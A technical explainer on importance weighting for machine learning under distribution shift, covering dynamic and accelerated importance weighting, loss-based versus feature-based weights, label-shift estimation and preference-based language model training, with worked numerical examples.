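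A mini-batch may contain very few examples of each class. Fang and colleagues (2026) use batches of 256 and skip any class with fewer than two training or two validation examples in the batch. With ten classes, this hardly ever happens. With a hundred equally common classes, a given class has fewer than two training examples in 27% of batches, and if the validation batch is the same size, the method skips the class 47% of the time. With a thousand classes, as in the image dataset ImageNet-1K, only about 3% of training batches contain two or more examples of a given class. A skipped class keeps its old weights, but if every class is skipped, the algorithm sets all the weights in the batch to zero and the network learns nothing from it.

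Two examples are not really enough either. Under the 30% noise above, two training images labelled "cat" are both birds 9% of the time. Kernel mean matching makes the weights average about 1, so both birds would get weights near 1 although their true weights are 0. The 2020 paper gives no CIFAR-100 results for re-matching hidden-layer features in every batch, because there are too few examples per class. Static importance weighting avoids the batch problem by matching all the data at once, but a validation set of 1,000 images still has only about ten for each of the hundred classes.

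### How covariate shift can disappear from the features

Under covariate shift, one can use plentiful unlabelled test images without splitting the data by class. But the features may not satisfy covariate shift even when the inputs do.

Here is an invented example. The task is to recognise poisonous mushrooms from photographs. Of the mushrooms without a ring on the stalk, 20% are poisonous, and of those with a ring, 80% are. These figures hold in both training and testing, but mushrooms with a ring make up 10% of the training photographs and 90% of the test photographs. Suppose that the network's features leave out the ring, and that whatever they do record is unrelated to the ring or the poison. Given the features, the probability that a mushroom is poisonous is

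- in training: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26
- in testing: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

The features have the same distribution in the training and test data, so every feature weight is 1. A classifier trained with these weights predicts a 26% chance that each mushroom is poisonous, so it labels them all edible and is wrong about 74% of the test mushrooms.

The true weights are 1/9 for mushrooms without a ring and 9 for those with one. They would raise the proportion of poisonous mushrooms in the weighted training data to 0.74, so even a classifier that can't see the ring would learn the right average. This agrees with the general result in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) that weights computed from the full inputs give the exact test risk of a classifier built on any fixed features, while weights computed from those features don't.

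Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the formula behind the example. The probability of a label given features z is an average of P(y given x) over all inputs x with those features. The average uses the training proportions of those inputs in training and their test proportions in testing. They write that the two averages agree in general only if the feature map is invertible. For a particular task, it is enough that all inputs with the same features have the same label probabilities, because their proportions then don't matter. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) discusses this remark as part of the wider question of when covariate shift passes from a larger set of information to a smaller one.

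The training data may give no hint of the problem. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the inputs are points in a square, and the label says whether a point is in the upper half. All training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, and all test points in the other two. Either coordinate alone predicts the training labels perfectly, and either has the same distribution in training and testing. Yet a classifier that uses the vertical coordinate makes no errors in testing, while one that uses the horizontal coordinate is always wrong. (No weights could help here, because training and testing have no inputs in common. With the mushrooms they could.)

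A trained network could leave out the ring, the feature needed to compute the weights, because ordinary training on the wrong distribution only weakly favours recording it. Information about the ring lowers the best possible mean loss in training from 0.573 to 0.500. In testing, it would lower the same classifier's loss from 1.075 to 0.500, a reduction about eight times as large.

#### When leaving things out helps

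Features are called sufficient if they keep everything relevant to the label. Jiao and colleagues show that weighting based on sufficient features can improve on weighting based on the full input. The feature weights still give the exact test risk, and they vary less than the full-input weights because they ignore shifts that don't affect the label. In one of their models, each irrelevant input that shifts multiplies the excess risk of full-input weighting by a constant factor, at least for large samples. Suppose ten irrelevant inputs are uniform in training, but in testing the density of each rises linearly from 0.1 to 1.9 across its range. Full-input weighting then has about 11 times the excess risk of feature weighting.

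Under covariate shift, however, feature weights are most accurate where they are least needed, because if the features are sufficient and the classifier on top of them is flexible, ordinary training already learns the right probabilities without weights. In the model above, weighting beats ordinary training only because the classifier has to make the same prediction for every input.

Their experiments are mixed. On six data sets, weighting in the feature space gave 1.6 to 11.4 points higher accuracy than unweighted training on the same features. One of these was Office-Caltech, photographs of objects from four sources. When the networks there started from ImageNet training, the full method did worse than ordinary training on three of the four sources, by roughly 10 to 17 points. (The shift between the sources may not be covariate shift.)

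#### Omitted variables in language models

The same problem arises with text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two density ratios. The "short" ratio is computed from a language model's representation of a text, and the "long" ratio from the full text and facts outside it, such as who wrote it. The short ratio doesn't capture shifts in anything the representation leaves out.

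Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error in the estimated test risk by a product of five factors. They don't discuss mushrooms, but the classifier that predicts 26% for every mushroom makes a convenient test of the bound:

| Factor | Value for the mushrooms |
|---|---|
| Typical error when predicting the loss from the features | 0.459 |
| Root mean square of the short weights | 1 |
| Variation in the loss that the omitted variables explain, relative to the first factor | 0.410 |
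| Variation in the weights that the omitted variables add, relative to the second factor | 2.667 |
| How closely those two variations go together | 1 |

The product is 0.502. The weighted risk estimate is 0.573 and the true test risk is 1.075, so the actual error is also 0.502 and the bound is exact here. In practice, one can measure only the first two factors and has to guess the other three or calibrate them by hiding known variables.

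In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used the results of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on competition mathematics problems to estimate how well it would do on altered versions. They combined short weights with a model that predicts the loss. The estimates were too optimistic when the alterations changed only surface details, and even more so when they changed the logic of the problem. Weights based on most of the simpler representations they tried, such as the one from the early language model BERT, barely reflected the change in logic. The mean square of these weights was close to 1, the value it would have with no shift.

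#### What labels add

A labelled validation set reveals the problem in the mushroom example. Matching each class separately gives poisonous mushrooms a class ratio of 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and edible ones 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. Training with these weights moves the prediction from 26% to the correct 74%. This works because the loss of any classifier built on the features depends only on the features and the label, so weights that are correct for that pair give its exact test risk. This argument is not explicit in any of these papers.

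But these weights are correct only for a classifier that uses those features. Suppose we then train a second network with them, as in static importance weighting, and this network does use the ring. It would estimate that 67% of mushrooms without a ring and 97% of those with one are poisonous, when the true figures are 20% and 80%. It would therefore classify every mushroom as poisonous and be wrong about 26% of the test set. The same network trained without weights would be wrong about only 20%.

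### Loss values

The loss depends on the label as well as the image, so methods that use loss values don't need to split the batch by class or estimate class ratios beforehand. Fang and colleagues made loss values the default in 2026, partly because they are simpler to use and partly because they gave higher accuracy than hidden-layer outputs in all twelve comparisons on noisy CIFAR-10.

The original argument for them was that the true weights do more than training requires. With the true weights, the weighted training average of any function of the examples equals its test average. To train a classifier, Fang and colleagues argued, it is enough to get this right for the loss of the current network:

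mean validation loss ≈ mean of (weight × training loss), at the current parameters

When the classifier's parameters change, it needs new weights. Many sets of weights satisfy this condition, and according to the paper, any of them can replace the true weights.

Kernel mean matching on the losses aligns the whole distribution of weighted training losses with that of the test losses, not just their averages. With unlimited data, an example's weight is the test density of its loss divided by the training density of that loss. By the averaging rule for merged examples, this weight is the average true weight of all training examples with the same loss, and the weighted training risk equals the current test risk.

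#### The right risk with the wrong gradient

However, an optimiser uses the gradient, which measures how the risk changes as the parameters change, rather than the risk itself. Two examples with the same loss can have opposite gradients. Fang and colleagues don't discuss this, so what follows is an inference from their method.

Take the 90/10 task and the simplest possible classifier, which ignores the image and has a single parameter b. It gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ), so a positive b favours A. The classes are equally common in testing, so the best value is b = 0. With unlimited data, the loss-based weights give:

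| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on A | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Loss on B | 0.693 | 1.313 |
| Weights of A and B | 1 and 1 | 5/9 and 5 |
| Weighted training risk | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| Test risk | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| Gradient of the weighted risk | −0.4 | 0.231 |
| Gradient of the test risk | 0 | 0.231 |

At b = 0 every example has the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish an A from a B, and all the weights are 1. The weighted risk is still correct. But raising b lowers the loss on A and raises the loss on B, both at a rate of 0.5. Since A's make up 90% of the training data, the gradient is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4, and the optimiser moves b up, away from the best value.

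At b = 1 the losses differ, and the method recovers the true weights exactly, so the gradient is correct and training moves b back down. Without weighting, the gradient there would be −0.169, and training would keep raising b to 2.2, where the classifier gives A a probability of 90%.

In this task the error corrects itself because the two losses happen to be equal at the best value of b. This doesn't happen with the mushrooms. A network whose features omit the ring starts by predicting 26%, where poisonous mushrooms have a loss of 1.347 and edible ones 0.301. The loss-based weights are 2.85 and 0.35, the same as those from class-by-class matching, and they push the prediction up towards 74%. Before it gets there, the prediction has to pass 50%, where the two losses are equal.

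With real photographs, the losses within each class are spread out, so near 50% the losses of the two classes overlap and the weights move back towards 1. With weights of 1, the gradient points back to 26%. The two effects balance somewhere below 50%, so the network still calls every mushroom edible unless random variation between mini-batches pushes it past 50%. Class-by-class matching avoids this problem because the class ratio doesn't depend on the losses. Loss-based weights that are computed at the start and then frozen also avoid it, so updating the weights is not always an improvement.

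More generally, the gradient is correct if all training examples with the same loss have the same true weight. It is also correct if, among examples with the same loss, the true weight is uncorrelated with the gradient.

#### Why losses suit label noise

That condition can nearly hold under label noise. Suppose that 40% of the labels in a ten-class task are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, and that the network gives the right class of every image a probability of 90% and each other class about 1.1%. A correct label then has a loss of 0.105, and a wrong one has a loss of 4.5. All the validation losses are 0.105, so matching the losses gives the true weights, 5/3 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones, and therefore the correct gradient.

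Real networks also get some correctly labelled images badly wrong. Suppose this happens for 5% of them, each with a loss of 4.5. About 43% of the training examples then have a high loss (the 40% with wrong labels and another 3% that are correctly labelled but hard), compared with 5% of the validation examples. Every high-loss training example gets a weight of 0.05/0.43, or about 0.12. The hard examples therefore get 93% less weight than they should, and most of the high-loss group's total weight goes to wrong labels. This is tolerable when 40% of the labels are wrong, but the network learns little from the hardest correctly labelled examples.

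The measured weights fit this account. In 2020, Fang and colleagues found that the loss-based weights clearly separated correct labels from wrong ones in the final pass over CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. In 2026, they found that mislabeled examples had weights near zero in the same setting.

How well loss values separate wrong labels from right ones depends on how far training has progressed. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, so right and wrong labels both have a loss of about 2.3. Later in training, a large network can memorise every training label, including the wrong ones. The training losses are then all close to zero, whether or not the labels are correct, and the weights go back to 1. The validation set may not help either, because Fang and colleagues included its images in the training data, so a network that memorises everything has losses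 near zero on that set too.

Good weights can delay or prevent the memorisation of wrong labels. An example with zero weight contributes nothing to the gradient, so it does not train the network to memorise its label. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network's predictions for mislabeled training images matched the withheld true labels much more often than the wrong labels used in training.

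#### What losses miss under covariate shift

Loss values work much less well under covariate shift. In the earlier example of classifying cats and dogs, 80% of the training photographs were taken by day and 80% of the test photographs at night. If the classifier does equally well on both kinds, the losses have the same distribution in both sets, so every weight estimated from them is 1, though the true weights are 0.25 for day and 4 for night. An update that lowers the daytime loss by 0.1 and raises the night loss by 0.2 then reduces the weighted training loss by 0.04 but raises the test risk by 0.14. After the update, the night photographs have higher losses and start to gain weight, so the losses reveal the shift only once the classifier has become worse at night.

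Losses also require labels, so unlabelled test images are no use here. A network can compute hidden-layer outputs for them, but not losses.

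## How do the iterative methods alternate between weights and classifier?

The simplest response to the circular dependency is to go round the circle once. Static importance weighting, as Fang and colleagues set it up in 2020, has three stages:

1. Train a classifier on the training data without weights. They used 20 passes over the data for Fashion-MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
2. Compute its features for all the training and validation examples, and run kernel mean matching on them once.
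3. Train a second classifier with the resulting weights, which never change.

The weights can only be as good as the first classifier's features, which ordinary training fitted to the training distribution. In the mushroom example, ordinary training did little to make the first classifier represent the ring on the stalk.

Label noise biases the features in another way, because a network that trains for long enough starts to memorise wrong labels. Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong and the first classifier has memorised a quarter of these. Then 70% of the training examples have a low loss: the 60% with correct labels and the 10% with memorised wrong ones. If all the validation losses are low, matching the losses gives every low-loss example a weight of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and every other example a weight of 0. One label in seven is still wrong in the weighted data, which is far better than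 40%, but the second classifier can't improve on this because the weights preserve the first classifier's mistakes.

One could now take features from the second classifier, estimate the weights again and train a third. Dynamic importance weighting does something similar, but in every mini-batch and with a single network.

### Dynamic importance weighting in one mini-batch

The network starts with random parameters and trains without weights for a while (a single pass over the data in the main experiments of Fang and colleagues). After that, every mini-batch goes through the same steps:

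1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of validation examples, and pass both through the current network.
2. Compute the features, which are either loss values or hidden-layer outputs split by class.
3. Run kernel mean matching on the features. Each weight has to lie between 0 and a limit B, and the average weight has to be close to 1.
4. Multiply the training losses by the weights, treating the weights as constants.
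5. Update the network with the gradient of the weighted loss.

The limit B was 10 on the CIFAR sets, 50 on Fashion-MNIST with label noise, and 100 on Fashion-MNIST with label shift. When a training example comes up again in the next pass, the method discards its old weight and computes a new one. Fang and colleagues mention averaging the old and new weights instead, which might help when batches are very small.

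For example, take a batch of ten training images, of which six have correct labels and a loss of 0.1, and four have wrong labels and a loss of 4.5. In the validation batch, 90% of the images have a loss of 0.1, and the other 10% are hard images with a loss of 4.5. Suppose the kernel treats the two loss values as completely dissimilar. The ten weights must add up to 10, and matching gives 90% of that total to the low-loss images, so each of the six gets 9/6 = 1.5 and each of the four high-loss images gets 1/4 = 0.25. The weighted mean loss is 0.54, the same as the mean loss of the validation batch, whereas the unweighted mean is 1.86. The images with wrong labels have 10% of the total weight instead of 40%, so they influence the update much less.

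#### Why the average can be 1 in every batch

The constraint on the average weight seems questionable, because in a batch of 100 examples from the 90/10 task with 7 B's, the true weights average only 0.87. Fang and colleagues even rescale the weights in their experiments so that they average exactly 1.

This is harmless here if the method computes new weights for each batch. If the validation batch is half A and half B, matching gives each of the 7 B's a weight of 50/7, or 7.1, instead of 5, and each A a weight of 50/93, or 0.54. The B's always make up half of the weighted batch, however many there are. The weighted loss is therefore half the batch's mean loss on A plus half its mean loss on B, which is an unbiased estimate of the test risk as long as the batch contains both classes. It is usually less noisy than the estimate with the true weights, since the number of B's no longer affects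 it.

#### Why the weights count as constants

The weights depend on the network because they are computed from its losses or hidden-layer outputs. Including this dependence in the gradient would defeat the purpose of weighting the training data. If the matching is exact, the weighted training loss equals the mean validation loss for any parameters, so the two would have the same gradient and the network would in effect train on the validation set alone. (This argument is not in the paper, and real matching is only approximate.) When Fang and colleagues trained on only the 1,000 validation images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 46%.

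#### Pretraining and updating the features

Fang and colleagues compared several versions of the method, which differ in where the features come from:

| Version | Source of the features | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Static | a separate network, pretrained without weights and then frozen | never |
| Dynamic, fixed features | a separate network, pretrained without weights and then frozen | in every mini-batch |
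| Dynamic, updated features | the classifier itself, from a random start | in every mini-batch |
| Dynamic, pretrained and updated features | the classifier itself, after 20 or 50 passes without weights | in every mini-batch |

With fixed features, an example's weight changes only because it is compared with a different random sample in each mini-batch. This version shows how much of the static method's weakness comes from biased features. If bias were the whole problem, matching again in every batch with the same features would hardly help. That was the result with loss values on CIFAR-10, where the improvement over static weighting came from updating the network. With hidden-layer outputs, however, most of the improvement appeared even with the features frozen. Biased features therefore explain only part of the gap between static and dynamic weighting.

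Pretraining helped the version that matches hidden-layer outputs but was optional for the version that matches loss values, probably because an untrained network has about the same loss on every example. Matching these losses gives weights close to 1, so the loss-value version starts with nearly ordinary training and needs no separate warm-up. An untrained network's hidden-layer outputs differ between images, but the differences have little to do with the classes, so the first weights are largely arbitrary. Fang and colleagues recommend using loss values without the long pretraining, which seems sensible for label noise because pretraining gives a network time to memorise wrong labels.

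### The accelerated version

Dynamic importance weighting solves a quadratic program to full precision in every mini-batch. The solvers mostly run on the CPU while the network trains on a GPU, so the data have to move back and forth. Much of this work is also pointless, as Fang and colleagues argued in May 2026, because the features are only an approximate basis for the weights and the network's next update makes the exact solution out of date.

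Their accelerated version keeps a stored weight for every training example, initially 1. For each mini-batch it does the following:

1. Look up the stored weights of the training examples in the batch.
2. Compute the features of the training and validation batches, by default the loss values.
3. Move the weights one step along the negative gradient of the matching objective.
4. Project the result back onto the constraints, which means replacing it by the nearest set of weights that satisfies them.
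5. Store the new weights, and use them in the weighted loss that updates the network.

Steps 3 and 4 together are called projected gradient descent. One can repeat them several times per batch, but all the reported experiments ran them once per batch. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 400 passes, so each image's weight was updated 400 times. The change cut the training time per pass on ImageNet-1K by more than 95%.

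In the batch of ten images, all the weights start at 1. The gradient of the kernel mean matching objective is 2(Kw − κ), where K is the table of similarities between training examples and κ measures how many validation examples lie near each one. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) = −6 for each of the six low-loss images and 2 × (4 − 1) = +6 for each of the four high-loss images. With a step size of 0.05, the weights move to 1.3 and 0.7. Their average is now 1.06, so the projection subtracts 0.06 from each, which leaves 1.24 and 0.64. A second step on the same batch would give 1.36 and 0.45. The exact solution is 1.5 and 0.25, so the first step covers about half the distance.

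#### What the stored weights change

Fang and colleagues present storing the weights as a way to save time. The formulas imply that it also fixes a problem with loss values described in the previous section, where the weights returned to 1 as soon as two classes had the same loss.

For the one-parameter classifier in the 90/10 task, the losses became equal at the best setting. Suppose the stored weights have already reached their true values of 5/9 and 5 by then. Every similarity in K is 1 when the losses are equal, so each entry of Kw is the sum of the weights. That sum is n, the batch size, because the weights average 1. Each entry of κ is also n, so the gradient of the matching objective is zero. The weights therefore stay at 5/9 and 5, and the classifier stays at its best setting.

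The mushroom classifier, which got stuck near 50%, benefits in the same way. Stored weights of 2.85 and 0.35 would stay the same when the losses become equal and keep pushing the prediction up.

The true weights match the training data to the validation data under any features. With unlimited data, a gradient step therefore leaves them unchanged even if the current features are poor, but mini-batches add noise to each step. Once the losses are equal, storing the weights preserves wrong ones as well as right ones, so the weights have to become accurate before then.

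#### Other divergences

Kernel mean matching is one way to measure how far the weighted training features are from the validation features. The accelerated version also works with other measures, which require changing only the gradient and the constraints. Fang and colleagues tried the objectives of KLIEP and least-squares fitting, and added a new method based on the Wasserstein-1 distance.

For KLIEP and least-squares fitting, the weight is still a sum of Gaussian kernels centred on validation examples. The algorithm stores and updates the coefficients of this sum, so the number of stored values depends on the size of the validation set, not the training set. An example's weight is then a function of its current loss, so two examples with equal losses always get equal weights, and the protection described above is lost. The accelerated version meets KLIEP's constraint on the average, one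 of the three obstacles from 2020, by projecting the coefficients back onto it after each step. This variant had the best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

The Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of mass moved times the distance it moves. In the batch of ten with equal weights, 60% of the training mass is at a loss of 0.1 and 40% at 4.5, while the validation batch has 90% and 10%. Matching them requires moving 30% of the mass from 4.5 to 0.1, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.3 × 4.4 = 1.32.

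The algorithm uses another definition of the Wasserstein-1 distance, as the largest possible value of a function's mean over the validation batch minus its weighted mean over the training batch. The functions allowed are those of the features whose slope is never steeper than 1, and the one that attains the maximum is called the critic. In the batch of ten, the critic can be minus the loss, because −0.54 − (−1.86) = 1.32. A gradient step then raises the weights of the examples to which the critic gives high values, here the low-loss images.

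For real data the critic is a small neural network, with a penalty that keeps its slope near 1. Training it adds a third optimisation inside the other two. Fang and colleagues limited the extra computation by training the critic on the first 50 mini-batches and then updating it three times per mini-batch. On CIFAR-10, the method was competitive when the critic took loss values as input but much less accurate when it took hidden-layer outputs, perhaps because a critic is easier to fit with one input variable than with hundreds.

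### What the convergence theorem proves

The 2020 paper gives no proof that the alternation settles down. The 2026 paper has one for the accelerated version, in which S is the number of outer iterations and the learning rate is c/√S:

mean of ‖gradient of the weighted training loss‖² ≤ (1/√S) · (2BM/c + 2cLσ² + 4cMTσ²/n)

The gradient is taken with respect to the network's parameters. B is the upper limit on the weights, and M is the upper limit on the loss. L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move, σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradients, T is the number of weight steps per network update, and n is the number of training examples. Training four times as long halves the bound. As S grows, the gradient goes to zero on average, so the network approaches a stationary point, where small changes to its parameters no longer lower the weighted loss.

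That loss uses the algorithm's current weights, and the theorem doesn't require them to be accurate. If every weight step has size zero, for example, all the weights stay at 1, the assumptions about them hold, and the theorem describes ordinary unweighted training. The only property of the weight updates that the proof uses is their size, so it also holds for steps in the opposite direction, which would worsen the match between training and validation data, as long as the weights stay within their limits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the weights approach the true ratio, or that the network approaches a stationary point of the test risk.

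Even this limited result depends on the strong assumption that, at each weight step, the absolute changes in all the weights add up to no more than the squared length of the network's step. If the network's parameters move by a distance of 0.1, the weights may change by a total of at most 0.01. In the batch of ten above, the first step changed them by a total of 2.88. Halving the network's step divides the limit by four. Fang and colleagues describe this as a learning-rate adjustment, but in their experiments they set the step sizes for the weights by hand (0.1 for kernel mean matching on CIFAR-10, for example) and report no rule that enforces the condition.

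The theorem therefore rules out one specific problem, that the weights and the classifier keep changing in response to each other forever. It does so by assuming that the weights change less when the classifier changes less.

(Another assumption is false as stated, though easy to repair. It says that projecting onto the constraints never increases the total absolute change in the weights. Raise one of ten weights by 1, and then restore the average. The weight ends up 0.9 higher and the other nine 0.1 lower, a total change of 1.8. The projection can at most double the change, so the last term of the bound should be twice as large, and the rest of the argument survives.)

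### A weight network on the classifier's features

In the methods so far, the weights are a list of numbers or a sum of kernels. For problems in which ordinary labels are missing, Atsutoshi Kumagai and colleagues at NTT instead train a small neural network to output the weights.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation*, start from a common situation. A bank, say, has a list of confirmed frauds and a mass of transactions that nobody has checked. Learning to classify from such data is called positive-unlabeled learning, and it works because one can subtract the positives from the mixture. If 30% of the unchecked transactions are frauds, then for any loss function

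0.7 × (mean over honest transactions) = (mean over unchecked transactions) − 0.3 × (mean over frauds)

The right-hand side needs no transactions labelled as honest. Kumagai and colleagues proved that the same approach works for importance weighting under joint shift. A large positive-unlabeled sample from the training distribution and a small one from the test distribution are enough to estimate the weights and the weighted risk. Their method alternates between estimating the weights and training the classifier, and it outperformed various existing methods on seven real-world data sets. *Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that trains classifiers to rank positives above negatives. This method works without known class proportions, but it is designed only for covariate shift.

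#### Two unlabelled sets

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to data with no individual labels. The learner gets two sets of examples and knows only the proportion of positives in each. Suppose that 70% of the patients at one clinic have a disease and 30% at another, and that patients with the disease look alike at both clinics, as do those without it. Then 0.875 times the first clinic's distribution minus 0.375 times the second's leaves 0.5 times the distribution of ill patients. The healthy patients cancel because 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375 × 0.7. Swapping the two clinics isolates the healthy patients instead.

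This setting includes many others. Proportions of 100% and 0% give ordinary labelled data. Proportions of 100% and a known lower figure give positive-unlabeled data, so the 2025 method is a special case. Proportions such as 80% and 20% describe noisy labels. The training and test samples can also be of different kinds. For example, the training labels can be noisy while a few clean labels come from the test distribution.

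The model has three parts:

- an encoder h, which turns an input x into features
- a classifier u, which predicts the class from the features h(x)
- a weight network v, which computes the importance weight from h(x) and the label

The weight network takes both the features and the label as input. It learns how to combine them and doesn't measure a distance, so Fang and colleagues' objection to including the label doesn't apply. It estimates a relative density ratio, a version of the weight chosen because it has a fixed upper limit.

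The method takes two steps on each mini-batch. The weight step updates v to reduce the squared error of the weights. It keeps the encoder fixed, because also training the encoder on this task risks overfitting. The classifier step updates u and h while keeping the weights fixed. Its loss mixes the weighted risk on the training data with the unweighted risk on the few test examples.

#### Collapse to zero weights

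The weights must stay fixed during the classifier step, because otherwise the optimiser could set them all to zero. The weighted training loss would then be zero for any classifier, so the classifier could learn nothing from the training data.

The weight step's objective does not have this flaw. For the ordinary density ratio, it is twice the least-squares fitting objective, apart from a constant. In the 90/10 task, zero weights score 0 and the true weights score −2.78, which is better because the objective is minimized. The collapse happens only if the classifier's objective is also used to choose the weights.

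Forcing the weights to average 1 would prevent the collapse to zero but not the underlying problem. In the 90/10 task, the optimiser could give each A a weight of 10/9 and each B a weight of 0. The average is still 1, but with mean losses of 0.2 on A and 1.0 on B, the weighted loss falls from the correct 0.6 to 0.2. In general, an optimiser that controls both the weights and the classifier will shift weight to examples on which the classifier already has low loss. The weights still change indirectly in the classifier step, because updating the encoder changes the weight network's input. But the gradient ignores this effect, so the updates do not systematically shrink the weights.

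#### How much the weights contributed

Kumagai and colleagues tested the 2026 method on seven tasks. Six used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two artificial shifts each. One shift changed which kinds of images occurred in each class, and the other swapped the labels of some kinds between training and testing. The seventh task was predicting diabetes from survey answers, with white non-Hispanic respondents in training and other groups in testing. The training sets had 5,000 examples in total. From the test distribution, the researchers used 100 to 300 examples for learning and another 200 for choosing settings.

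The method was the best, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, on six of the seven tasks. Compared with training the same network on the same data with every weight set to 1, its weights raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 points on the six image tasks and lowered it by 0.3 points on the diabetes task. Most of the gains were below one point. With swapped labels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, learning from the few test examples alone gave a higher average than the weighted method. Overall, using both data sets together seems to have mattered more than the weights.

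The method also requires knowing the class proportions. The true proportions were 70% and 30%, and Kumagai and colleagues randomly shifted each assumed proportion up or down by 10 points. Accuracy on MNIST with swapped labels fell from 74.4% to 68.5%, a larger drop than the gain from weighting.

### Language models

The same alternation works for language models that learn from human preferences. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train them, trains on a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response. It gives each response an implicit reward, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model to its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss is low if the preferred response has the higher reward. For example, if the rewards are 3 and 2, the loss is 0.31 when people preferred the first response and 1.31 when they preferred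 the second.

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*, added dynamic weights to this loss. In each round, the model processes a training batch and a batch from a small validation set. A density ratio estimator then compares the two batches using either their losses or their pairs of implicit rewards, and the resulting weights multiply the training losses. The rewards preserve more information than the losses. For example, rewards of 3 and 2 give the same loss as rewards of −1 and −2, although the first pair of responses has become more probable during training and the second less probable. Weights computed from rewards also separated relevant from irrelevant training examples more clearly than weights computed from losses.

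Lodkaew and colleagues tested three shifts, each with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant examples in the training data:

- The training responses were all helpful but some were harmful, and the test distribution contained only helpful and harmless ones.
- The training prompts came from science and science fiction, and the test prompts from science alone.
- The preference labels in training reflected American and Indian culture, and those in testing reflected Indian culture.

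Overall, the model's responses won about 4% more of their comparisons than with standard direct preference optimisation. The gain was smaller for the cultural shift than for the other two, and performance fell as the shifts became more severe. The weak result for culture is a little surprising, because that shift changes the labels, as label noise does, and loss-based weights do best on images when the labels are noisy. The two cultures may agree on most pairs, which would leave little for the weights to correct. The choice of density ratio estimator made no significant difference.

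Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, used a much cruder method that never updates the weights. An older model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, wrote 15 answers to each question in six reasoning data sets, and Jiang and colleagues kept the answers that agreed with the majority. Before training on them, they computed one weight per answer:

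weight = (mean loss on the validation set) / (loss on this answer)

For every answer, the loss multiplied by its weight equals the mean validation loss. The weights therefore meet the condition that Fang and colleagues set for loss values in 2020. By their argument, these weights could replace the true ones, although they are not density ratios.

Training with the weighted loss barely improved average accuracy, which was 34.2%, against 34.0% without weights. Jiang and colleagues reached 40.4% by discarding the 20% of answers whose weights were furthest from 1 and training on the rest without weighting. They blame the crude estimate for the failure of the weighted loss. The weights were also frozen (and capped, for stability), so they met the condition only at the start of training. Matching the whole distribution of losses, as kernel mean matching does, is much stricter than matching the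 mean, and would have ruled out most weights of this kind.

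## Is the dependence on a classifier a problem under label shift?

Under label shift, all examples of a class have the same importance weight, so a ten-class problem has only ten weights. With labelled test examples, one can find these weights by counting how often each class appears in the training and test sets. Counting requires no features, so the circular dependency doesn't arise.

The version of dynamic importance weighting that uses hidden-layer outputs starts with the same count, then estimates the within-class ratios. Under pure label shift these ratios are all 1, so estimating them can only add noise.

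Often there are no labelled test examples. Lipton, Wang and Smola describe a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for months the classifier finds about that many. In January it suddenly finds 5%. Pneumonia has presumably become more common, but its true share needn't be 5%, because the classifier makes mistakes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proposed black-box shift estimation, which corrects the count for these mistakes. The classifier is a "black box" because the method uses only its predictions. (The idea is older. Epidemiologists had a similar correction for screening tests in 1966.)

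### Correcting the count

Take the 90/10 task again, with a classifier trained without weights that recognises 90% of the A's and 60% of the B's. These two rates are the same in training and testing, because the images within each class keep their distribution. Multiplying them by the training proportions gives a table C of predicted and true classes, called the confusion matrix:

| | True A | True B |
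|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Predicted B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |

Multiplying each column by the weight of its class turns this into the table for the test distribution. Each row must then add up to the share of test images that get that prediction. When the classes are equally common, the classifier calls 65% of the test images A and 35% B, so

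0.81 w(A) + 0.04 w(B) = 0.65

0.09 w(A) + 0.06 w(B) = 0.35

or C w = m for short, where m lists the predicted shares. The solution is w(A) = 5/9 and w(B) = 5, the true weights. Taking the predicted shares at face value would have given B a weight of only 3.5.

One can estimate m from unlabelled test images, and C from labelled training images that the classifier did not train on. Lipton and colleagues suggest that with a lot of data, reusing the classifier's own training images might be acceptable, though it would introduce a small bias. That looks too optimistic for deep networks, because if a network has memorised its training labels, the table shows no mistakes and the method returns 3.5.

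The calculation doesn't require an accurate classifier, or one trained on the right distribution. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow, if the shift is a label shift, every test class occurs in training, and C is invertible. With two classes, C is invertible if the classifier predicts B at different rates for A's and B's, which can be true even of a classifier that is usually wrong.

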